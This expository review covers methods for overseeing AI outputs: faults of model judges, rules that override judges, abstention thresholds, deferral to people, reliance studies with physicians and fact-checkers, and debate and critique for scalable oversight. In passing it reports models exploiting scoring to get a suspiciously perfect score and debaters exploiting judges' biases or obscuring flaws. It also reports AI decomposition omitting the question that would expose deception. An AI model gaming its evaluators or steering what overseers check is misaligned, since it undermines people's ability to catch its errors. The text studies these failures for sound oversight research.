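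Atasoy and colleagues also reviewed many of the disagreements by hand. When both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71 percent of cases in one dataset and 87 percent in the other. Some of the models' apparent errors were therefore probably mistakes in the labels. But the two reviewers had co-written the study and had read the models' explanations, which may have influenced them.

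### Known faults of model judges

The best-documented fault of model judges is leniency. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Since only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, a judge could miss most of the invalid feedback and still seem highly accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5 percent, but it also rejected about 16 percent of the valid feedback.

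Combining the judges helped only a little. A majority vote caught 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected raised this to 30.9 percent, with a false alarm rate of 4.5 percent. Models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much extra votes help. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Not all judges are lenient, however. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark, found that one of two judges mostly scored answers too low and the other mostly too high. An organisation can't tell whether its own judge is too harsh or too lenient without checking it against human verdicts.

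Irrelevant features of an answer also affect judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) collects evidence that they tend to prefer longer answers, favour answers in a particular position, overlook faulty reasoning when the final result is right, and give credit for fake references. Stronger judges show these faults less, but in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger judges changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

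Wahi's report adds examples from several months of running such judges in production. It lists eleven kinds of failure, caused by biased judges, faulty scoring software, wrong reference labels, and models that learn to exploit the scoring. In one case, a program kept reserving memory without releasing it, which would eventually make it crash. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. Another judge praised code as "defensive" because it caught every error, although the code then discarded the errors without reporting them. In a contract review, a judge treated a stray semicolon as more important than an illegal three-year term.

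Wahi revised the code-quality judge's instructions in four rounds without improving its exact agreement with the reference scores. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 42.6 to 51.9 percent. Human experts supplied only 15 of the 54 reference scores, and a model calibrated against those experts supplied the rest, so these percentages partly measure agreement between models.

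### When a rule and a judge disagree

Wahi concludes that a model judge should advise and that fixed rules should take precedence, so the judge's approval cannot override a mechanical rejection. In Wahi's system, one model proposes changes to another model's instructions. Mechanical checks limit the size of each change, search for forbidden instructions and confirm that the result still has the right format. A model judge then reviews any change that passes. The software applies a change only if it passes both the checks and the judge's review, and reverses it if performance drops on a new test run.

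The system stopped or reversed 13 changes in about fifty rounds. Six broke fixed rules, two of them by exceeding a limit that the proposing model hadn't been told about. Another six satisfied both the rules and the judge, and only the new test run showed that they made performance worse. One of these cut the pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. The last change produced a suspiciously perfect score on a test that no system could pass legitimately. The priority rule therefore prevents a persuasive output from overriding a mechanical rejection, but it doesn't help when both checks approve something bad. A software team can catch such mistakes by running its tests again, but a hospital can't try out a dose on a patient to see whether the check was right.

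The rule can also do harm when the mechanical check is poor. Pavlíček and colleagues' system used fixed rules to check that a judge's verdict matched its own assessment of the evidence. In 18 of the 34 cases described above, these rules changed a definite verdict to "not enough information". On a set of real-world claims, they lowered accuracy by six points, to 65.0 percent, so they must have overturned some correct verdicts. Some interventions were still useful. In one case, the judge's verdict was "supported" although its reasoning indicated that the claim was false, and a rule stopped that verdict from going out.

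An automatic rejection should take priority when the rule tests something every acceptable output must do, such as name a program that exists. It should get less priority when the rule relies on an incomplete list or a formatting convention. Althoubi's gate applies this distinction by blocking commands with broken syntax but only warning about unfamiliar options.

### Returning no answer

Abstention means a system returns no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. The confidence score might be the model's own estimate, or the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. For example, if a model answers 100 dosing questions and gets 30 wrong, a threshold might withhold 40 answers, including 24 of the wrong ones. The physician then receives 60 answers, of which 6 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 30 to 10 percent. However, the threshold also withholds 16 correct answers.

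Withholding answers with low confidence scores works only if wrong answers tend to score lower. If 30 of 100 answers were wrong and the scores were unrelated to correctness, withholding 40 answers would remove about 12 wrong ones and leave about 18 among the remaining 60, so the error rate would still be 30 percent. Abstention is also weak against misleading outputs, because a model may be as confident in a wrong answer as in a right one.

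Too much caution makes a system less useful. *LiveFact* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fake news, gave GPT-5.2 evidence that explicitly contradicted 1,390 false claims. The model correctly called 83.24 percent of them fake and called only three real. *LiveFact* attributes the remaining errors mainly to cautious refusals. A physician who receives no answer still has to choose a dose, so a system may pass the case to a person instead of stopping.

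A check can also reach no verdict, and the designer has to decide what happens then. If Althoubi's command checker finds no options in a program's help text, it lets the command through. The edit program rejects an edit when it can't determine where the edit belongs. The worst choice is to hide the missing verdict. An early version of Wahi's system entered a score of 3 whenever it couldn't read the judge's reply. Deleting the judge's scoring instructions then appeared to improve the judge, because a constant 3 was closer on average to the reference scores than the judge's real verdicts were.

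### When errors are rare

As the earlier dosing example showed, flags become less reliable when fewer outputs are wrong, and the effect is stronger when errors are very rare. Suppose a check examines 1,000 outputs, catching 80 percent of the wrong ones and mistakenly flagging 10 percent of the correct ones. The table shows the results if 100 outputs are wrong and if only 10 are.

| | 100 wrong outputs | 10 wrong outputs |
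|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 90 | 99 |
| All flagged outputs | 170 | 107 |
| Share of flagged outputs that are wrong | 47% | 7.5% |
| Outputs passed | 830 | 893 |
| Wrong outputs among those passed | 20 (2.4%) | 2 (0.2%) |

In the second case, software that withholds every flagged output blocks 99 correct answers to stop 8 wrong ones. That may be worthwhile if a wrong answer could kill somebody and a replacement is easy to get, but it probably isn't for routine questions. If 1 percent of outputs are wrong, the false alarm rate must be about 0.8 percent or lower for at least half of the flags to be right. An exact rule can achieve that, but the 15 percent that Kumar and colleagues measured for an informed judge is far too high.

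This problem may not show up in testing, because test sets often contain a much larger share of errors than ordinary use. Four fifths of the commands in Althoubi's test were invalid. If only 100 in 10,000 were invalid, the version with a 7 percent false alarm rate would catch about 96 of them and raise about 693 false alarms. That is a good reason to let the option check warn instead of block.

The number of flags is also a poor estimate of the number of errors. The check flags 10.7 percent of outputs in the second case, although only 1 percent are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring a judge's two error rates on a sample with human labels and then adjusting the raw result. Here one subtracts the false alarm rate from the share of flagged outputs and divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false alarm rate:

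(0.107 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.01

The adjustment recovers the true error rate of 1 percent, but when errors are rare it is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate were 9 percent instead of 10, the same 107 flags would imply an error rate of about 2.4 percent.

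## Sending doubtful outputs to a person and choosing what to show

Deferral means passing a case to a person because the AI is likely to get it wrong. Usually, the organisation uses the AI's answer if the AI's confidence is above a set threshold, and a person decides otherwise. The organisation also has to choose what to show that person, such as the case alone, the case with the AI's sources, or the AI's answer and reasons as well.

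### When deferral improves accuracy

In the earlier abstention example, a threshold withheld 40 of a model's 100 dosing answers, including 16 correct ones. Suppose the hospital sends those 40 questions to a pharmacist. If the pharmacist gets 34 right, the hospital has 88 correct doses (54 from the model and 34 from the pharmacist) instead of the 70 that the model gets right alone. If an overworked pharmacist gets only 12 right, the total is 66, which is worse than using the model for everything.

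The gain depends on how many cases go to people and how much better people are on those cases:

gain in accuracy = share deferred × (people's accuracy on deferred cases − AI's accuracy on deferred cases)

For the first pharmacist, this gives 0.40 × (0.85 − 0.40) = 0.18, or 18 percentage points. The pharmacist's accuracy on the other 60 questions does not affect this figure. A person who is less accurate than the model overall can still improve the result if they are more accurate on the cases where the model does poorly. But if people do equally poorly on those cases, deferral adds work without improving accuracy.

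### The Google DeepMind fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested deferral on fact-checking. The Google DeepMind team took 1,918 sentences from answers that its Gemini chatbot, then called Bard, gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the team treated the majority label as correct.

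The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded the runs with faulty formatting and took the majority verdict of the rest. The AI's confidence was the share of these remaining runs that agreed with the majority. This score was fairly well calibrated, meaning it roughly matched how often the AI was right.

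The team recruited 475 human raters through Prolific, an online platform, without selecting them for fact-checking skill. Individually they were right 75.1 percent of the time. Pooling their votes on each sentence raised this to 80.6 percent, which was still below the AI's 87.7 percent.

The team then set the threshold at 62 percent, which sent 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the pooled human votes 71.3 percent. The combined system reached 89.3 percent, significantly better than the AI alone. The figure can be rebuilt from its parts:

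| | Sentences | Correct verdicts (approx.) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on everything | 1,918 | 1,682 | 87.7% |
| AI on the least confident sentences | 280 | 169 | 60.5% |
| AI on the sentences it keeps | 1,638 | 1,513 | 92.4% |
| People on the least confident sentences | 280 | 200 | 71.3% |
| AI and people combined | 1,918 | 1,713 | 89.3% |

Deferring to people added about 30 correct verdicts, or 1.6 points. The gain was small because only 15 percent of the sentences went to people. Deferring many more would not have helped, because the AI was more accurate than people where it was confident.

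Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so an organisation should expect a somewhat smaller gain on new cases. However, a range of thresholds below 74 percent also gave better results than the AI alone, so the finding does not depend on a single threshold.

An organisation can avoid this problem by choosing its threshold on one set of cases and checking it on another. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes using experts' evaluations of AI answers for this purpose. The method automates as much work as possible while keeping the error rate among released answers within a limit, and sends the rest to experts, whose workload depends on how strict the limit is. Suppose a hospital wants to show that fewer than 5 percent of released doses are wrong. If the true rate were 5 percent, a random sample of 59 released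 doses would contain no errors about 5 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). An error-free sample of that size is therefore reasonable evidence for one threshold fixed in advance, but much weaker evidence if the hospital tried twenty thresholds on the same sample and kept the best.

### Nine ways of showing the AI's work

The AI's verdicts on the 280 deferred sentences were poor, but its searches might still have found something useful. Jain and colleagues therefore showed the AI's work to nine groups of raters, each in a different display, while a tenth group worked unaided. Each group had about 72 people. Eight displays used different combinations of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and stated confidence. The ninth was a simple debate between two complete fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts.

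The most useful comparison is between raters who saw only the evidence and those who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. The figures below are the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 deferred sentences:

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
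| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The paper does not state the 45 percent figure, but it follows from the other two figures in the row. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped raters most when the AI was right and misled them badly when it was wrong. The evidence alone helped when the AI was right, did no detectable harm when it was wrong, and was the only display that significantly improved accuracy over unaided work.

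Raters who saw search results without selected quotations scored 68.7 percent, and those who saw the debate scored 64.9 percent. Neither score differed significantly from the unaided group's. These raters may have ignored the material, and the debate had twice as much text as the next longest display. Wrong verdicts significantly reduced accuracy when shown with a confidence score, but not when shown alone.

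Raters followed the AI's mistaken verdicts even though the tutorial and the display both warned them that it could be wrong. The team also offered to double the hourly pay of raters who reached 80 percent accuracy. The bonus helped unaided raters do better on the sentences that the AI got wrong, but did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. All nine displays increased the time that raters spent on each sentence.

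The table also suggests why a display that works well on ordinary cases may be wrong for deferred ones. If the raters' accuracies in the last two columns stayed the same, showing the reasoning and verdict would be better than showing evidence alone only if the AI were right on more than about 74 percent of cases. It was right on 60.5 percent of the deferred sentences. Deferral selects cases where the AI is weak, so an organisation should test its displays on deferred cases rather than on a random sample.

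### What happened with practice

To measure the whole system, the team collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence but no verdict. Their pooled votes were right on 84.5 percent of the deferred sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3 percent accuracy on the full set, compared with 89.3 percent when the deferred sentences went to unaided raters. Some raters already had practice because earlier participants could take part in this round, so the two-point improvement mixes the effects of evidence and experience.

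Raters improved with experience. In a third wave of experiments, unaided individuals from the same pool scored 82.7 percent on the full set, up from 75.1 percent in the first wave. The improvement in pooled votes is less clear, because the paper gives both 80.6 and 84.7 percent for the first wave, against 85.8 percent for the third. Deferral still helped, and showing raters evidence made almost no difference. The combined system reached 90.3 percent with unaided raters and 90.5 percent with raters who saw evidence.

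The fullest display, which showed evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the deferred sentences from 74.1 percent without help to 70.0 percent, and the combined system's accuracy dropped to 88.9 percent. Jain and colleagues conclude that the right form of help changes as people improve. A display that helps hospital pharmacists in their first month may therefore be useless or harmful a year later, and the hospital would find out only by repeatedly comparing their work with and without it.

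### When confidence selects the wrong cases

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study also led by Rishub Jain, found much less benefit. It tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants on questions that included graduate-level science, long documents and attempts to deceive. On 952 test questions, the AI alone scored 68.9 percent and pooled human answers 49.9 percent. The best deferral rule reached 69.3 percent, but the study was far too small to distinguish that 0.4-point gain from zero.

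People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so they had relatively little to add. Sending exactly those questions to people could still have raised accuracy to about 78 percent, but nearly all of that gain was lost because the AI's confidence did not identify them. On the deception tasks, confidence was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, even though people had a real advantage on some of these tasks. In one dataset, people noticed attempts at social manipulation, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats.

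On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7 percent of the time and unaided people were right 28.4 percent of the time, so sending all of these questions to people would have lowered accuracy. A low confidence score means the AI may be wrong, but it doesn't show that the available person is more likely to be right. The participants were not specialists, and experts might have done better on the science questions. In the DeepMind study, by contrast, people were almost 11 points better than the AI on the deferred cases.

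Xu and colleagues also tried dividing each question into parts and giving people only the parts the AI was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by 42 points on the graduate-level science questions. It had no effect on deception, because the AI divided up the apparent subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and never included a separate question about whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously. The results for individual tasks rest on few questions, but the deception result matters for oversight because an AI that decides which questions people answer can leave out the one that would expose a problem.

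A better rule would compare the AI with the person directly. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper that they revised in August 2026, show how to do this for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose an AI gives a probability x that a statement is true, and the probability is calibrated. If software simply follows it, the decision is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the share of correct decisions among people who see the same probability. Software should decide when

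max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and a person should decide otherwise. For example, if the AI's probability is 95 percent and people who see it are right 88 percent of the time, the software should decide. If it is 55 percent and people are right 70 percent of the time, the case should go to a person.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated V(x) in one fact-checking experiment, used it to predict the accuracy of five designs, and tested the predictions in a second experiment. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. People gave too little weight to confident AI predictions, mainly because they were overconfident about their own information. The best design therefore automated the confident cases and sent the uncertain ones to people with the AI's probability. Leaving out the probability made no detectable difference, since a figure near 50 percent gives a person very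 little information.

The answer changes if people have to make every decision, as a law or an organisation's policy might require. In that case, people did significantly better when they saw the AI's probability, and showing it as one of three levels, like a traffic light, worked about as well as showing the exact figure.

Those experiments took place in mid-2024 with GPT-4o, then a leading model. Agarwal and colleagues then used the human results to estimate, without a new experiment, what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of 2026. The best design would still send a substantial though much smaller share of cases to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. The estimate concerns statements that both people and the AI can check. Still, it suggests that the accuracy gains in the DeepMind study, which also used an older model, may not last.

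People may keep an advantage longer where they have information that the AI lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists either AI predictions or additional information about the patient's context. The context improved their performance, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, which can lead them to count the same clue twice. In the dosing case, a pharmacist may know that a patient has passed no urine for a day when the model has only a creatinine value. The model could be confident and wrong, so a hospital would need a separate rule that sends such patients to a person whatever the model's confidence.

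### Two reliance rates

Overall accuracy does not measure how well people use advice, because it combines cases where advice helps with cases where it harms. Schemmer and colleagues developed two rates that measure these cases separately. The adoption rate, which they call relative AI reliance, is how often people adopt correct advice when their own answer was wrong. The resistance rate, which they call relative self-reliance, is how often people resist wrong advice when their own answer was right. Ideally both would be 100 percent. Someone who always follows the AI has an adoption rate of 100 percent and a resistance rate of zero, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse.

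*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates among 46 physicians working in dermatology. The AI system, CORA, searched guidelines and a textbook and answered with citations. It used Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians answered unaided, saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own answer.

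Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent over 736 decisions. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Another 498 answers stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. The adoption rate was 64.3 percent (110 of 171) and the resistance rate was 64.6 percent (31 of 48).

Accuracy improved so much because physicians had far more chances to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. They were wrong and CORA was right in 171 decisions, while the opposite was true in only 48. If those numbers had been reversed, the same two rates would have produced about 31 corrections and 61 new errors. A hospital therefore cannot assume that physicians who benefit from a good model would also benefit from a poor one.

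The same counts imply that CORA's answer was right in 87.5 percent of the decisions, compared with 82.6 percent for the assisted physicians. CORA improved the physicians' answers, but the assisted physicians did not do better than CORA alone, so the study did not show complementarity.

The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA or used ordinary reference works. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the question again, and the study cannot separate the effect of the citations from that of CORA's answer.

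### When a citation supports the wrong answer

The physicians' ratings of the citations make the average resistance rate look less reassuring:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted the advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: resisted the advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

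When a citation seemed to support wrong advice, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 cases without apparent support. Such a citation might be about the right disease and drug without showing that the advice is correct.

Physicians had reason to take the citations seriously. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of them saw a supporting citation and 65.8 percent otherwise. Apparent support is useful evidence on average, but it fails when CORA is wrong and someone needs to notice the error.

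The figures on wrong advice are imprecise because they rest on only 48 decisions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the resistance rate when citations appeared supportive runs from 17 to 53 percent. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Some questions may also have made both the answer and the citation look plausible. The study therefore shows that apparent support and deference are associated, but not how much deference the citations caused.

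### Evidence with and without an answer

The DeepMind and physician studies seem to conflict on the effect of showing evidence. Quotations helped the DeepMind raters without making them more likely to accept the AI's errors, but physicians resisted CORA's errors much less when citations seemed to support them. The most likely explanation is that the physicians saw the AI's answer as well as the evidence.

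The DeepMind raters who saw only evidence had to work out a verdict from it, while the physicians saw CORA's answer and had to judge whether the passages supported it. When Jain and colleagues added the AI's reasoning and verdict to the same kind of evidence, accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong fell from 64 to about 45 percent. The results of the two studies therefore agree for the one arrangement they share, a wrong answer shown with evidence.

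This could happen with the cefepime label, for example. If the screen shows only the row for healthy kidneys beside the model's answer of 2 g every 8 hours, the two match, and a hurried pharmacist may check no further. The pharmacist has to work out which row applies if the screen instead shows the full table and the patient's creatinine, but not the model's answer.

Other differences between the studies may also have contributed. The DeepMind raters were members of the public who checked single sentences and could search the web. The physicians were answering questions in their own field and were told not to consult other resources. Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment that would present right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, passages that only share its topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages. Adding a group that sees the passages without the answer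 would test the explanation directly.

An AI that shows people evidence without its answer can still mislead them by picking only passages that favour its own conclusion. The DeepMind system looked for material both for and against each claim, and software confirmed that its quotations were verbatim. For deferred cases, current evidence supports showing inexperienced reviewers the sources but not the AI's verdict, provided that the sources include what reviewers need to reach a different answer.

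### Explanations, confidence and warnings

In a favourable setting, citations can help people correct both wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns cases in which a court may rule against somebody who has not responded to a claim. Reviewers who used an assistant with citations checked the legal requirements faster and more accurately than reviewers without it. For major defects, their rates of correctly rejecting invalid cases and correctly accepting valid ones were each 9 percentage points higher. They were not significantly more confident in their answers. Citations probably work well here because a reviewer can often settle a specific requirement by reading the relevant passage.

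*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people use AI advice that may be false. People tended to rely less on wrong answers when they saw sources or inconsistencies, while explanations alone could make them rely more on both right and wrong answers. The review suggests that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to test. In one of the experiments, explanations also led people to ask fewer follow-up questions.

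Breaking an explanation into steps does not reliably help people tell an AI's good advice from its bad advice. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people checked facts with an AI that showed intermediate steps and supporting documents. They averaged 66 percent accuracy, compared with the AI's 70 percent. They put some effort into the steps and rejected some of the AI's advice, but they did not pick out the bad advice well enough to match its accuracy.

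Showing people two possible answers has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues gave people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, on the questions where it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the AI's 37.7 percent. But it rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. People tended to choose the first answer even when the second was right.

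Teams of people and AI systems can still do better than their AI members. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered slightly more than a third of the questions correctly on their own, while teams reached 81.7 percent. Picking the best AI on the team for each question would have given about 75 percent. When people changed their answers, most replaced a wrong answer with a correct one from an AI, though some teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion. Only 7.7 percent of final answers differed from both AI answers, so people rarely overruled the AI systems when the two agreed.

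Higher stated confidence can also push people away from an AI's answer. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested an AI that judged whether statements were truthful or deceptive. When the AI had low accuracy, people's judgments generally moved further from its judgments as its stated confidence rose, especially when it called a statement deceptive. Some of this distrust may have been justified, since the AI was often wrong. A confident verdict is also further from the middle of the scale, so a cautious person will differ from it more even if the stated confidence doesn't influence them.

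A confidence score can be badly calibrated, as it was for the deception tasks that Xu and colleagues tested. People can also give it too little weight, as they did with confident predictions in the work on V(x), or it can make a wrong verdict more persuasive, as seems to have happened in the DeepMind study. A hospital with a reliable confidence score may benefit more from using it to decide which doses a pharmacist checks than from showing it to the pharmacist.

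General warnings that an AI can make mistakes have weak and mixed effects, according to Blanchard and colleagues. Specific descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising. In one experiment they review, such descriptions improved error detection and appropriate reliance across three kinds of task. A pharmacist using the dosing model can act on the warning "this model often ignores poor kidney function" by checking kidney function, but "this model can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer. The evidence for specific warnings is still limited, and an organisation can write them only once it knows where its model fails.

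Software might also detect over-reliance from how people work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in a model's replies and recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people. Those who let more of the errors into their final work tended to skip the task instructions, copy whole sections and keep returning to the model's replies. Some hesitated over a false claim and asked the model about it, but still accepted it. Those who caught more errors read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted. These are correlations from student-age volunteers on everyday tasks such as planning a trip, so software cannot yet use them to identify a careless pharmacist. But they suggest that software could warn only people who appear not to be checking.

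## Critiques and debates shown to the person deciding

Sources and explanations usually come from the model that gave the answer, so they tend to support it. A critique comes from a second model, the critic, and describes what is wrong with the answer. In the dosing case, a critique might point out that the answer doesn't account for the patient's weak kidneys and cite the row of the label's table that applies. The physician can then check the clearance and that one row, which takes about a minute, instead of deciding whether the model's dose looks right overall.

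### A smaller claim to check

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe how this worked on a programming task. The program had to build a tree, a branching structure with a single root, from n nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees added up to a given number s. A node's subtree is the node and everything below it. For some values of s no such tree exists, and a correct program has to recognise them. A model wrote a program that tested for these values only by checking whether s was smaller than n.

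That check is too weak. The root's subtree contains all n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one node, so the lowest possible sum is

n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

A star, in which every node except the root is a child of the root, reaches this minimum. With three nodes, the sum must be at least 5, but the program would try to build a tree with a sum of 3.

A weaker model, judging the program on its own, retraced the sample inputs and one trivial case, tabulated the results and accepted the program. The table looked like careful checking, but it didn't include the kind of input on which the program fails. When a critic pointed out the lower bound and gave a failing input, the judge derived the bound again, traced a case such as n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program.

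A critique helps because the critic finds the flaw, which takes more skill than confirming it. It therefore helps most when someone can check the error in isolation, such as code that fails on a particular input or a figure taken from the wrong row of a table. It helps less when an answer is wrong on balance, such as a treatment plan whose choices are each acceptable but together too risky for a frail patient. Critiques are also better at exposing wrong answers than at confirming right ones. A valid objection shows that the answer is wrong, but if the objection is false, the critic may have missed the real error.

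### How debate and consultancy work

Critics make mistakes too, and a judge who hears only the critic may not notice them. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and respond to each other over a fixed number of rounds, either in turn or at the same time. A person or a weaker model judges the debate.

The proposal depends on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. An opponent can defeat a false argument by refuting any one of its steps. A debater that defends 2 g every 8 hours has to dispute the creatinine result, the formula or the label's table. Whichever it chooses, its opponent can point the physician to the document that settles the point.

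This premise fails if the false argument is so long or technical that the judge can't tell which step is faulty. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. It also fails if the judge has a predictable weakness, such as a preference for longer answers, because a debater can exploit that weakness whichever side it argues.

In consultancy, one model argues for one answer and has no opponent. In many versions the judge can ask it questions before deciding. This resembles a person questioning a chatbot, so it is a natural baseline for debate. The comparison depends, though, on who chooses the answers:

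| Arrangement | Who chooses the answer | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | The experimenter, who picks the wrong answer half the time | Arguments for one answer |
| Open consultancy | The consultant | Arguments for one answer |
| Assigned debate | The experimenter, who gives each debater one answer | Arguments for both answers |
| Proposer-critic debate | The proposer, after which the critic agrees or disagrees | The answer, its defence and the critic's view |

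In assigned consultancy, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it is right only half the time. An open consultant chooses which answer to argue for, and a judge who always believes it is right as often as the model is. Debate therefore looks better when compared with assigned consultancy than it would compared with an ordinary chatbot, which doesn't argue for a wrong answer half the time.

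### Experiments from 2018 to 2024

In the first experiments by Irving and colleagues, debaters revealed information about an image, which helped a limited judge classify it more accurately. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of the main studies of critiques that followed. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found the same for model-written code. Critiques suit code review well because a reviewer can often settle an objection by running the program.

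The critics in these studies also reported problems that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but wrote outputs that were harder to criticise, so better models don't automatically make oversight by critique easier.

Debate took longer to show benefits. Parrish and colleagues (2022) showed people short debates about a long text and found no significant gain in accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) had better results when skilled human debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but not when GPT-4 debated. Khan and colleagues (2024) then found gains with AI debaters, also using a text hidden from the judge.

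*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended these tests to mathematics, coding, logic and tasks that combine text with images, using weaker models as stand-ins for human judges. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when the judge could see everything. When models chose which answer to defend, judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

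Much of the benefit in the early experiments therefore seems to have come from giving the judge evidence they lacked. That would be valuable to a manager who has no time to read a 300-page contract, but less so to a physician who already has the laboratory result and the label on the screen.

The debaters' replies to each other may also contribute less than the name "debate" suggests. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, whereas training models as consultants made no difference. But the judge was almost as accurate as in debate, at about 77 percent, when two consultants argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, so refutations added little to the benefit of reading both sides.

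### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge that can see the whole task. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, whose answers software can verify. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

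They measured the judges with macro-F1, which is stricter than accuracy. An F1 score combines the share of a class that a judge finds with how often the judge is right when it names that class. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for correct and wrong answers. The hospital software in the earlier example flagged 24 of 30 wrong doses and 14 of 70 correct ones, which gives it an accuracy of 80 percent and a macro-F1 of 78. Software that approved every dose would have an accuracy of 70 percent but a macro-F1 of only 41, because it would find none of the wrong doses.

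The table shows how much debate added to each judge's macro-F1. It also shows how often judges that reached a correct verdict had done their own checking, according to a review of their written reasoning.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Own checking in consultancy | Own checking in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
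| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

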